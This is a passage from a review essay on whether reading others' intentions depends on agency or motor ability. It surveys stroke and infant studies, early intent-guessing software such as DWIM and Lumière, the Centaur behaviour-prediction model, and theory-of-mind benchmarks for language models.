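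The Italian results also contain evidence against the motor account. Seven of the 21 patients with apraxia had no deficit in judging gestures and averaged 25.6 out of 30, while the other 14 averaged 17.9. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite several more reports of patients who perform actions badly but recognise them normally. One patient, J.R., had a disease that gradually destroyed brain areas involved in controlling movement. Over three years J.R. became worse at performing actions but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as other people.

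Rumiati (2010) observes that theorists who tie thought closely to movement mostly rely on deficits that occur together, while their opponents rely on dissociations. The dissociations matter more here because the question is whether the ability to act is necessary. Either side can explain why two deficits often occur together, but a patient with apraxia who reads gestures normally is a problem only for theorists who tie thought to movement. However, Vannuscorps and Caramazza estimate that the standard test for an individual patient has only about a 60% chance of detecting a deficit as large as two standard deviations, so some of the patients who seemed unaffected may have had a milder problem.

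### Three-month-olds in sticky mittens

The best evidence that acting helps people understand others comes from infants. Babies usually start to reach for things successfully between four and six months. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) let three-month-olds get hold of toys earlier than this by giving them Velcro mittens, which stuck to a toy bear or ball on contact. Half the infants had a 200-second session with the mittens before a test of how they interpreted other people's actions, and half had it afterwards.

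In the test, each infant watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infant lost interest. Researchers then swapped the toys' positions. The person reached either for the other toy, using the same arm movement, or for the original toy in its new position. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. Those who had already worn the mittens looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, as if they had expected her to keep the same goal. The other infants showed no such difference.

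Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 infants who had practised with 30 who had only watched, and found an effect of practice but not of watching. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 studies and counted six independent samples in which sticky mittens changed how infants perceived other people's actions. They found much weaker evidence that the mittens improve infants' own reaching. Only three of five independent studies found an improvement, and not all on the same measure or at the same time. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation that infants understand reaching better because they have become better at it. The mittens might instead draw infants' attention to what hands do to toys.

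Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) raise a further problem, which is that trained infants recognise another person's goal only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys as in their training. An infant who understood that people reach for things they want should also apply that idea to a bare hand.

Infants with no training also understand more than the mittens test suggests. *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?* (2019), a summary from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, describes experiments by the same group in which three-month-olds saw a person reach over a barrier to make an object light up. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if she still took the roundabout path. They seem to have expected her to reach efficiently, although they couldn't yet reach for things themselves. Van den Berg and Gredebäck note that a pooled analysis found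 a larger effect in infants who had used the mittens, so practice may still help.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Infants who can't yet reach already see a reach as having a goal, but they don't assume that the goal is an object rather than a place. When a hand moves towards the toy on the left, its goal could be the toy or the location. After the swap, an infant considering both possibilities has no reason to find one reach more surprising than the other. Practice with the mittens could then make the toy seem the likelier goal. In Bayesian terms, practice would change infants' prior over goals without teaching them that people have goals.

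Sommerville and colleagues also describe how ten-month-olds who systematically pulled a cloth to retrieve a toy were better at identifying the goal when someone else did the same. Pulling the cloth to get the toy is closer to planning than a motor skill alone, because it requires choosing a means to an end. But the result is only a correlation, and the infants who did well may have been more advanced in general.

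### Learning an ability and using it

Even if people have to act in order to learn to understand actions, they may not need to be able to act when they use that understanding later. A violinist who learned to recognize bowings by playing may still hear which one a colleague has chosen after arthritis has ended her career.

Many findings don't show whether people understand actions by using their own ability to act. Scientific American (2008) reported that professional basketball players were nearly twice as good as sports journalists at predicting from film whether a free throw would go in. The players may imagine taking the shot as they watch, or years of practice may have taught them which details to look for.

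The stroke studies test whether understanding an action depends on being able to perform it now. J.R. had performed ordinary actions long before the disease, so the case can't show that J.R. could have learned to recognise them without ever acting. The mittens studies, which do address learning, suggest that practice helps, but the barrier experiments show that infants can expect efficient reaching before they have learned to reach. People born without arms provide evidence on both questions, since they have never practised with the missing limbs and can't use them now. The participants who had no hands at all provide the clearest evidence that recognising an ordinary hand action in full view requires neither past practice with hands nor the present ability to use them.

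A machine that has to discover for itself how actions lead to results must act at some point during training, even if it later only interprets other people. But a machine never needs to act if it can learn from a record of what others did, as ToMnet did.

### Everyone in these studies has goals

All of the participants could plan. *How People Born Without Hands Reveal Brain Flexibility* (Technology Networks) describes a brain-imaging study of people who do everyday tasks with their feet, with and without tools. Someone who cuts paper with their feet knows what scissors are for and how to plan the cut. When people without arms watch hand actions, brain areas that control their mouths and legs become active. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this happens after the person has recognised the action, but a defender of simulation could say they are simulating the goal with whichever limb they would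 use.

The simulation that Gordon, Heal and Goldman had in mind doesn't depend on motor ability. A person without arms, or a stroke patient who can no longer wave goodbye, can still imagine believing that the trains are running and wanting to go home. Evidence against motor simulation therefore doesn't show that people read minds without using their own decision-making.

Very young infants aren't a case without agency either. Liu writes that "Infants are agents," and Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite evidence that even fetuses at 22 weeks move their hands differently depending on where the movement will end, and that newborns slowly stretch an arm towards things in front of them.

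These studies only separate understanding actions from the motor skill of performing them. A direct test of the goal claim would need a participant who understood other people but had never wanted anything, and no such human exists.

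## How much general knowledge it takes to read intentions

A machine can have one ability and almost nothing else, so studying machines is a good way to find the least knowledge that reading intentions requires. Since the 1960s, programmers have been writing software that guesses what its users mean, and these programs differ enormously in how much knowledge they contain.

### The idea of an AI-complete problem

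Researchers used to call language understanding "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would be as hard as building a general intelligence. The name is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from computer science. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a certain large family of problems and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the family. Computer scientists prove this by showing how to translate one problem into another. Nobody has a proof of that kind for language, only an informal argument. Almost any fact can affect the meaning of some sentence, so a machine that understood every sentence would have to know nearly everything people know.

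Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Move my three o'clock, I've got to pick Sam up from school." The assistant has to know that a "three o'clock" is an appointment, that moving it means changing the time and not the room, and that "pick up" means collect. Sam is probably the speaker's child. Schools often finish at about three and the trip takes time, so half past three is too early. The other people at the meeting will have gone home by eight in the evening, though the calendar may be free then. If the meeting happens every week, the speaker probably wants to move only today's. And if the appointment is with Sam's teacher, at the school, the assistant should check before moving anything.

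These facts are simple, and a small program could store them all, but the next request will depend on different ones. A system needs broad knowledge mostly because people might ask for many different things, so a designer who can restrict the requests can also restrict what the system has to know.

The idea of AI-completeness also blurs the difference between understanding a request and being able to carry it out. A schoolchild can understand the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although mathematicians have failed to answer it for more than two centuries. People can put any problem into words, but a machine may understand the words without being able to solve the problem.

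### Guessing what a computer user wants

Warren Teitelman wrote one of the first programs of this kind, DWIM (short for "Do What I Mean"), for the programming language Lisp. When a command produced an error, DWIM looked for a similar command that would work, for example by correcting a misspelt name. It needed a list of valid names and some rules about typing slips, and it had no information about what the user was working on. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remembers using a DWIM command on a Symbolics Lisp machine and being surprised by how often it worked.

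A story in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, shows what DWIM lacked. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, the text editor added a dollar sign to the end of backup files' names. A programmer typed "delete \*$" to clear out his backups. He had none, so DWIM changed the command to "delete \*" and began to delete everything on the disk. He stopped it after it had destroyed about half a dozen files. A spelling corrector compares only characters, and the two commands differ by just one, but somebody who knew why people delete backups would not have confused them.

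Microsoft's Lumière project, which Eric Horvitz and colleagues began in 1993, tried to work out what help a user of an office program needed. It used the user's recent actions, such as searching through menus or pausing after selecting something, and any question the user typed. From these, a Bayesian network built with experts' help calculated the probability of each need in a fixed set. This was Bayesian goal inference, but it couldn't identify a need outside that set.

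Before building Lumière, the researchers had human experts do its job by watching a user's screen from another room and sending advice. The experts could often tell what the user was trying to do, but they were seldom certain. Even when the advice was wrong, users tended to try the features it described, which made the experts think they had guessed correctly. The experts lacked evidence about the particular user, not general knowledge. The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that Microsoft included in Office 97, used a reduced version of Lumière with no lasting profile of the user, and it became notorious for offering unwanted help with letters.

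Newer systems don't rely on a fixed list of needs. In 2025 researchers at Google built one that reads a series of screens and what the user did on each, then describes the user's overall aim in a sentence. A small language model summarises each step separately, and a second model infers the aim from the summaries. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did about as well as a much larger one. Small models tended to add details that were not on the screens, so the researchers removed unsupported details from the examples used to train the second model. Some ambiguity remains whatever the model's size. If somebody compares two products and buys one, the screens may not show whether they chose it for its price or its features.

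Such a model is small compared with other language models, but it has learned from a huge amount of text about shopping, travel and calendars. From the screens the parent used to reschedule the meeting, it could infer that the user wanted to move a three o'clock appointment to half past four. It could not infer anything about Sam, because nothing on the screens mentions him.

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover as much human behaviour as possible with one model. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into English to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript contains the instructions and what one participant saw, chose and won on each trial. The researchers then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained them to predict the participants'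 choices. The added parameters equal 0.15% of the original number. The researchers later published their results in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

They measured predictions with the logarithmic score. The table shows the averages converted back into probabilities, so 64% means that the model scored as well as if it had always given a 64% chance to the option the person chose.

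| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | not tested |

The specialised models draw on years of theory about particular kinds of decision, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one of the original experiments. In one study, participants predicted how someone would behave in economic games. Centaur predicted people's behaviour correctly 64% of the time, but only 35% of the time for an artificial agent with matching statistics. The study's human participants were also more accurate about people than about the artificial agent.

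One can predict a person's choices without knowing what the person wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows. Centaur is still useful evidence about the claim about general knowledge, because it tests whether one body of knowledge is enough to predict people in many situations. Most of its critics say it uses that knowledge less than its scores suggest.

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the left button six times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Centaur beat the specialised models even when Xie and Zhu told it nothing about the task.

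Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur fitted human behaviour best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. Given only the list of earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, although it did best with the original text.

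The order to output J is a strange test of a predictor. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant does, and in the rest of the transcript the participant often presses something other than J. A good predictor should therefore predict that this person will ignore the order. The results without any instructions are stronger evidence for Liu and Ding's view. But Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach.

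Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models that they trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by only 16%. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. Removing these details accounted for about three quarters of the total drop, so patterns in earlier choices can't generally explain these models' performance. Xie and Zhu's result holds for the tasks they examined, but those tasks aren't typical.

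In the same study, model size hardly mattered for predicting new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur if the researchers trained enough added parameters. On 18 experiments that none of the models had trained on, the larger models were clearly better. Making a trained Qwen model ten times larger improved its average logarithmic score by 0.014 on the familiar experiments and 0.104 on the new ones. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained model on the familiar experiments, but only 3 did on the new ones. A model can therefore predict people well in a familiar setting with little general ability, but it needs much more when the setting changes.

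Another critique, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), tested what Centaur does when it makes the choices itself. The test was a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People usually notice within several rounds and change machines. When Centaur played by continuing its own record of choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Plain Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting a simulated player's choices but better at switching machines.

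A high score can hide this failure because a rule that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right in most rounds. It is wrong only when the player changes machines, which is when the player's choice is the best evidence of what they are trying to do. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test it hadn't trained on, where participants have to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like people in three other simulations, but Namazova and colleagues found that it departed from human behaviour in one of them, a slot-machine task. Critics quoted in Science (2025) add that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can.

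### Does theory of mind improve with general ability?

If reading minds depends on general knowledge, models that know more should usually be better at it. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) compares questions about characters' beliefs with questions about events in the same stories. The stories contain 100 events in which people move between rooms. A belief question might be "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matching factual question asks where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were both in the room with her. Both questions have the same answer, but the factual question specifies which event to look for.

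Every model did better on the factual questions than on the belief questions. Qwen 3.5 models never got a belief question right after failing its factual version, as we would expect if a model must follow the story to follow the characters' thoughts. Other models occasionally did, so either this requirement isn't strict or some of those answers were lucky. Knowing where everyone went wasn't enough to answer the belief questions, since models often got only the factual question right.

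General progress in models raised scores less than one might expect. On the belief questions, GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4 differed by only 9%. Across several theory-of-mind tasks, Gemma 4 31B beat the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and o3-mini was best on three tasks and worst on the fourth. All the models scored lowest on a task that required reasoning about a character's goal. Answering questions about these stories depends heavily on tracking a long list of movements, and some wrong answers came from a model running out of space while reconstructing the list. The stories are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would understand the request about Sam. Also, none of the models tested is among today's strongest.

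Researchers can also try to improve theory of mind by itself. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that rewarding small models for correct answers (reinforcement learning) raised their scores on a set of stories called Hi-ToM by about 40%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 84.5%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. The training didn't change the models' mathematics scores, so it looks like a way to improve theory of mind without increasing general ability.

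Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, checked whether such gains carry over to other tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on every combination of three datasets. Training on one of them, FANToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave, raised the model's FANToM score from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, which they kept out of training, all seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the model before this training. Training on a different dataset reduced the FANToM score to 14.5%.

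Hi-ToM questions nest beliefs up to four levels deep, as in "A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks". Sarangi and Salam trained the model on the first three levels and tested it on all four.

| Levels of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| After training on levels 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The earlier study also found large gains on the fourth level and treated them as generalisation. But someone following the nested beliefs would find four levels harder than one. The trained model did better on four levels than on one, which suggests that it was using a pattern in the computer-generated stories. So these experiments don't show that a small model can acquire broad theory of mind without broad knowledge. They don't rule it out either, since Sarangi and Salam used one small model and 900 training examples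 from each dataset.

### Disturbing the parameters

Researchers can damage a language model on purpose to see which abilities fail together. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that most affected a model's performance on theory-of-mind stories. They excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, then replaced each remaining one with the average of the other values in the same part of the network. Altering as little as 0.001% of the parameters did damage. The average score of Llama 3 8B on the stories fell from 61.7% to 49%, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 66.9% to 43.4%. Altering parameters at random had no such effect.

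Other abilities deteriorated too, so the result does not establish that the models have a separate theory-of-mind module. The altered models were worse at copying out a passage they had just read, especially a long one. Most also did worse on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Their ability to predict ordinary text declined only slightly. In the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, scores rose on one type of false-belief story but fell on the easier comparison stories, which is hard to explain as damage to mind-reading in particular.

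Wu and colleagues trace the effect to the way these models represent word order. Most of them use rotary position encoding, which rotates the numbers representing each word by an angle that depends on the word's position. The alterations disrupted this encoding and, as a result, how the model selects which earlier words to use. Jamba, which doesn't use this encoding, did slightly better on the stories after the same procedure. A reader who loses track of the order of events can't say what a character saw before leaving the room, but will also have trouble with most other questions about the story.

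The experiment therefore does not separate theory of mind from general comprehension. The two abilities failed together, as making and recognising gestures did after the strokes, and this may be because both need the same basic mechanisms. That fits the claim about knowledge, though the result concerns how models process text more than the knowledge they contain.

### Broad knowledge and goals

How much knowledge a system needs to understand an intention depends on the request. A calendar program can handle "Move my three o'clock to four" with a list of appointments and a few rules of grammar. It fails when the speaker leaves out the new time and mentions their child Sam instead, because the right answer depends on facts about children and schools that the program's designers had no reason to include. A narrow system works as long as its domain includes everything needed to tell the likely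 intentions apart. People's subtler wishes often depend on things outside any one domain, so the claim that reading intentions takes general knowledge is roughly right for a system that has to deal with whatever people happen to want.

Mitchell argues that such breadth may require goals. She writes that human intelligence is "deeply interconnected with our goals and values", and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert goals. She expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing. This seems right about people, but like the studies of infants and stroke patients, it doesn't show whether a machine could learn the same facts without having goals.

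Centaur's training shows how a system can predict people's choices without pursuing their goals. When a participant keeps playing a slot machine that rarely pays, the training rewards Centaur for giving that machine a high probability, and Centaur gets no credit for points that a better choice would have won. A player trying to win points could use the same knowledge to pick the other machine. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs only one task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about somebody else. The paper means this as an objection to calling Centaur a general model of the mind, but it also fairly describes a predictor that covers a wide range of human behaviour.

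Training a model to be a useful assistant doesn't seem to improve its predictions of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not to complete tasks, with versions that had received further training. According to Oh and Gobet's summary, the further training made models match human behaviour less well, across model families, sizes and training objectives.

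## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

Language models are obvious candidates for a system that models intent without being an agent, because most of their training consists of predicting text. Researchers have mostly tested them with stories that psychologists wrote for children. They still disagree about whether a model that answers correctly has theory of mind or has only learned how such stories usually go.

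### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known of these tests in 1983. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home not knowing that the cat was moved, and the test-taker has to say where he will look for it.

The right answer is the basket. Young children tend to name the box, because that is where the cat is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, say children start to give the right answer between the ages of four and six.

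Someone who reasons about John's mind will answer "basket" based on what John saw, not where the cat really is. But someone could also reach that answer by always naming the first place in the story, by assuming that the main character in this sort of puzzle must be wrong, or by remembering the puzzle. The task also covers only part of intent modelling. The question includes John's goal of finding the cat, so nobody has to work out what he wants.

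### Kosinski's results and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 40 false-belief tasks. The May 2020 version solved about 40% of them, and the January 2022 version solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the November 2022 version, also known as GPT-3.5, scored 93%, the level of nine-year-olds. Nobody had designed these models to track beliefs, and Kosinski suggested that the ability was a by-product of learning language, since human writing often describes people who believe different things.

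Some of the tasks used mislabelled containers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to this story and to the one about the cat, each of which should have changed the answer.

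| Ullman's change | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
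| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 did get a second question right, about which snack Sam loves eating. But it answered wrongly when given an earlier version of the prompt that contained an accidental extra space.

Ullman argues that the eight failures should count for more than the dozens of successes. He compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right but fails at 213 × 261. Such a machine has probably memorised its answers, which would not be clear from its score of 99%.

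Some of these failures may have little to do with modelling minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. Models often failed to infer that Sam would recognise what was in a see-through bag. According to Keller and Eisenmann, many of the errors disappeared when the story stated such steps explicitly. Those models lacked a fact about transparent containers, which supports the knowledge claim.

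Kosinski responded to critics with a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Each task now had eight stories. One contained a false belief, and three were controls in which the character believes the truth, for example because Sam looks inside the bag first. The other four were the same stories with the two answers swapped. Every story came with one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, again the level of six-year-olds.

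This scoring is strict. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 19% of the tasks. GPT-3.5's 20% therefore doesn't mean that it was guessing, since tossing a coin for every answer would solve an average of one task in 65,536.

ChatGPT-4 also passed a variation that GPT-3.5 had failed, in which a cousin tells Sam to ignore the label. It answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5 in Ullman's nearly identical story. Kosinski reports that the training data of all these models predate September 2021, so ChatGPT-4 hadn't learned the answer from Ullman's paper.

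These results sharpened a dilemma Kosinski had posed at the start. Since psychologists accept the tests as evidence that children have theory of mind, they should either accept them as evidence about models too or rethink the tests. Ullman rejects both options, because people judge a mind partly by what they know about how it works. For example, people don't consider a recorded "have a nice day" friendly, because they know it's a recording. A child passes the false-belief task after hearing a tiny fraction of the language a model has read, so the same answer can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a model.

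Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that language models should be held to the same standard as animals. Researchers who study animals try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before they credit an animal with theory of mind, and they rely on several kinds of evidence.

### GPT-4 and the new curtains

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests. GPT-4 and the human volunteers both answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining odd social situations, and worse only at recognising a faux pas.

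In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get some others. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but it usually replied that the story didn't specify whether Lisa knew. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

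Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might come up with several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might rank them correctly but decline to pick one. So they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every item correctly.

A model that always answered "didn't know" would have done just as well. To check for that, the researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions: one suggested that the speaker didn't know, one suggested that the speaker did, and one was neutral. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, as people's did. In the neutral version, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

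Meta's LLaMA2-70B had outscored humans on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. On the new stories, its answers were about the same whether the story was neutral or suggested that the speaker knew, and it reported an offensive remark in every story. Its perfect score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, so the original test had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

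Strachan and colleagues think GPT-4's caution may come from training meant to stop it inventing facts. They also suggest that people settle on an interpretation because they have to act on it, while a language model never has to. If so, being an agent would mainly make people more ready to commit to inferences they can already make. The training explanation is simpler, since one change of wording was enough to remove the caution.

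The same researchers gave alterations like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of them. This weakens Ullman's argument, because if such a failure shows that a model has no theory of mind, it should show the same about a person.

The standard task may also be easier for a machine than for people, who know where the cat is and have to set that knowledge aside. According to a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adults overestimate how likely a mistaken character is to search the place where they themselves know the object is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside.

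### The same problem in two settings

In newer tests, researchers try to use material that no model can have seen. Getachew and Saparov gave GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 the classic story in which Anne moves Sally's toy, and both scored 100%. On randomly generated stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same generator. When the models named a wrong place, they most often chose the first room where the two characters had met. On long stories, GPT-4's most common failure was to say that it didn't have enough information.

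*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) checks GPT-4o's answers against one another. It defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Anyone with such a model should be able to use it in unfamiliar settings, both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

In the first setting, Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason likes at least one of the fruits, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He will usually open the box, because crossing the room makes sense only if he thinks the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes.

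Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and contents. They compared its answers with a set of rules that captures human judgement by combining beliefs, desires and costs, and with simpler versions that omit some of these. GPT-4o's answers matched the full set best. Always answering "box" would match the full rules 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's answers matched the full rules better than they matched that strategy, so it was doing more than naming the nearest container.

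The second setting is a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each film may be an action film, a romance or both. The character likes at least one of these genres and has beliefs about the genre of each film. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket, so every situation in the first setting has an exact counterpart here. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers in one setting matched those in the other.

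| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character wants | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

If GPT-4o applied a single causal model to both settings, these numbers should be close to 1. The worst result is for desires, which matter most for intent modelling.

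GPT-4o's inferences also failed to fit its own predictions. Suppose it is told that someone waited for the later film, believing it was a romance, and it infers that she likes action films. This inference is strange but consistent if GPT-4o would also predict that an action fan with those beliefs will wait. To test for consistency, Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out which inferences GPT-4o's predictions implied and compared them with its actual inferences. In a more lenient test, they fed each inferred mental state back in and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the action that the mental state was supposed to explain. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both settings.

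Some of the mismatch between settings may be reasonable. Someone who opens the nearest box reveals little about their tastes, so an observer has to rely on prior expectations, and more people probably dislike romances than oranges. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. But these differences don't justify the failure on the lenient test, which stays within one setting and accepts any mental state that would explain the action.

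The paper gives no human consistency scores, so it isn't clear how close people would come to a perfect score. It also covers only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested in November 2024.

### Games against an opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models and people play games in which anticipating an opponent helps. They define mentalization as inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices.

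In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that adapts to the employee's past choices and to its prediction of what the employee will anticipate. Each game lasts 150 rounds. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. The table shows average earnings per round.

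| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time. Every model earned more when it had to predict first, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were at chance level and Gemini's were below it. Across the groups, players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being harder to exploit.

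GPT-5 did better at rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about the player. It outscored people against all three and did best against the most sophisticated one, whereas people did slightly worse as their opponents improved. DeepSeek's scores dropped sharply. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategic reasoning to the choices, and the results suggest that GPT-5 judged its opponent's depth of reasoning more accurately than people did.

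The test conditions favoured the models. They received a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three or four seconds per move and no record. The opponents were also programs that followed fixed rules, so a player could beat them by finding patterns, without thinking about minds. Because everyone was playing for points, the games can't be used to separate reading an opponent from pursuing a goal. The data on GPT-5 date from August to October 2025.

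### A model of minds or many regularities?

These results may show that language models have learned a causal model of minds, like the one theory-theory attributes to people. The models may instead have learned many regularities about stories, such as that characters look for things where they left them. Either would explain why a model answers the question about John and the cat correctly.

An unusual change to the story could distinguish a system with a causal model from one that relies on a collection of regularities. Suppose shops in Sam's country sell only popcorn and chocolate, and always label a bag with the snack it doesn't contain. A system with a causal model should revise several answers at once: what Sam expects to find, what she will tell a friend on the phone, and whether somebody who hates popcorn would open the bag. It should also be able to infer what she wants to eat from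 the bag she chooses. A system that relies on regularities would probably get some of these right and others wrong, depending on which were closest to examples in its training.

By that standard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o look more like collections of regularities. GPT-4's answers to the reworded faux pas stories are harder to explain that way, because they changed with what each version implied about the speaker.

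Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, in two older open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They took a head's output from one story, inserted it while the model was reading another, and measured how much the answer changed.

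One group of attention heads in the middle layers signals whether a character's belief still matches the world. Another group, in later layers, then retrieves the location. In Qwen, largely the same heads also handle similar problems that involve no mind. In one, a photograph still shows a food truck on its old street after the truck has moved. In another, a copy of a Python list keeps its old contents when the original changes, while a second name for the same list shows the change.

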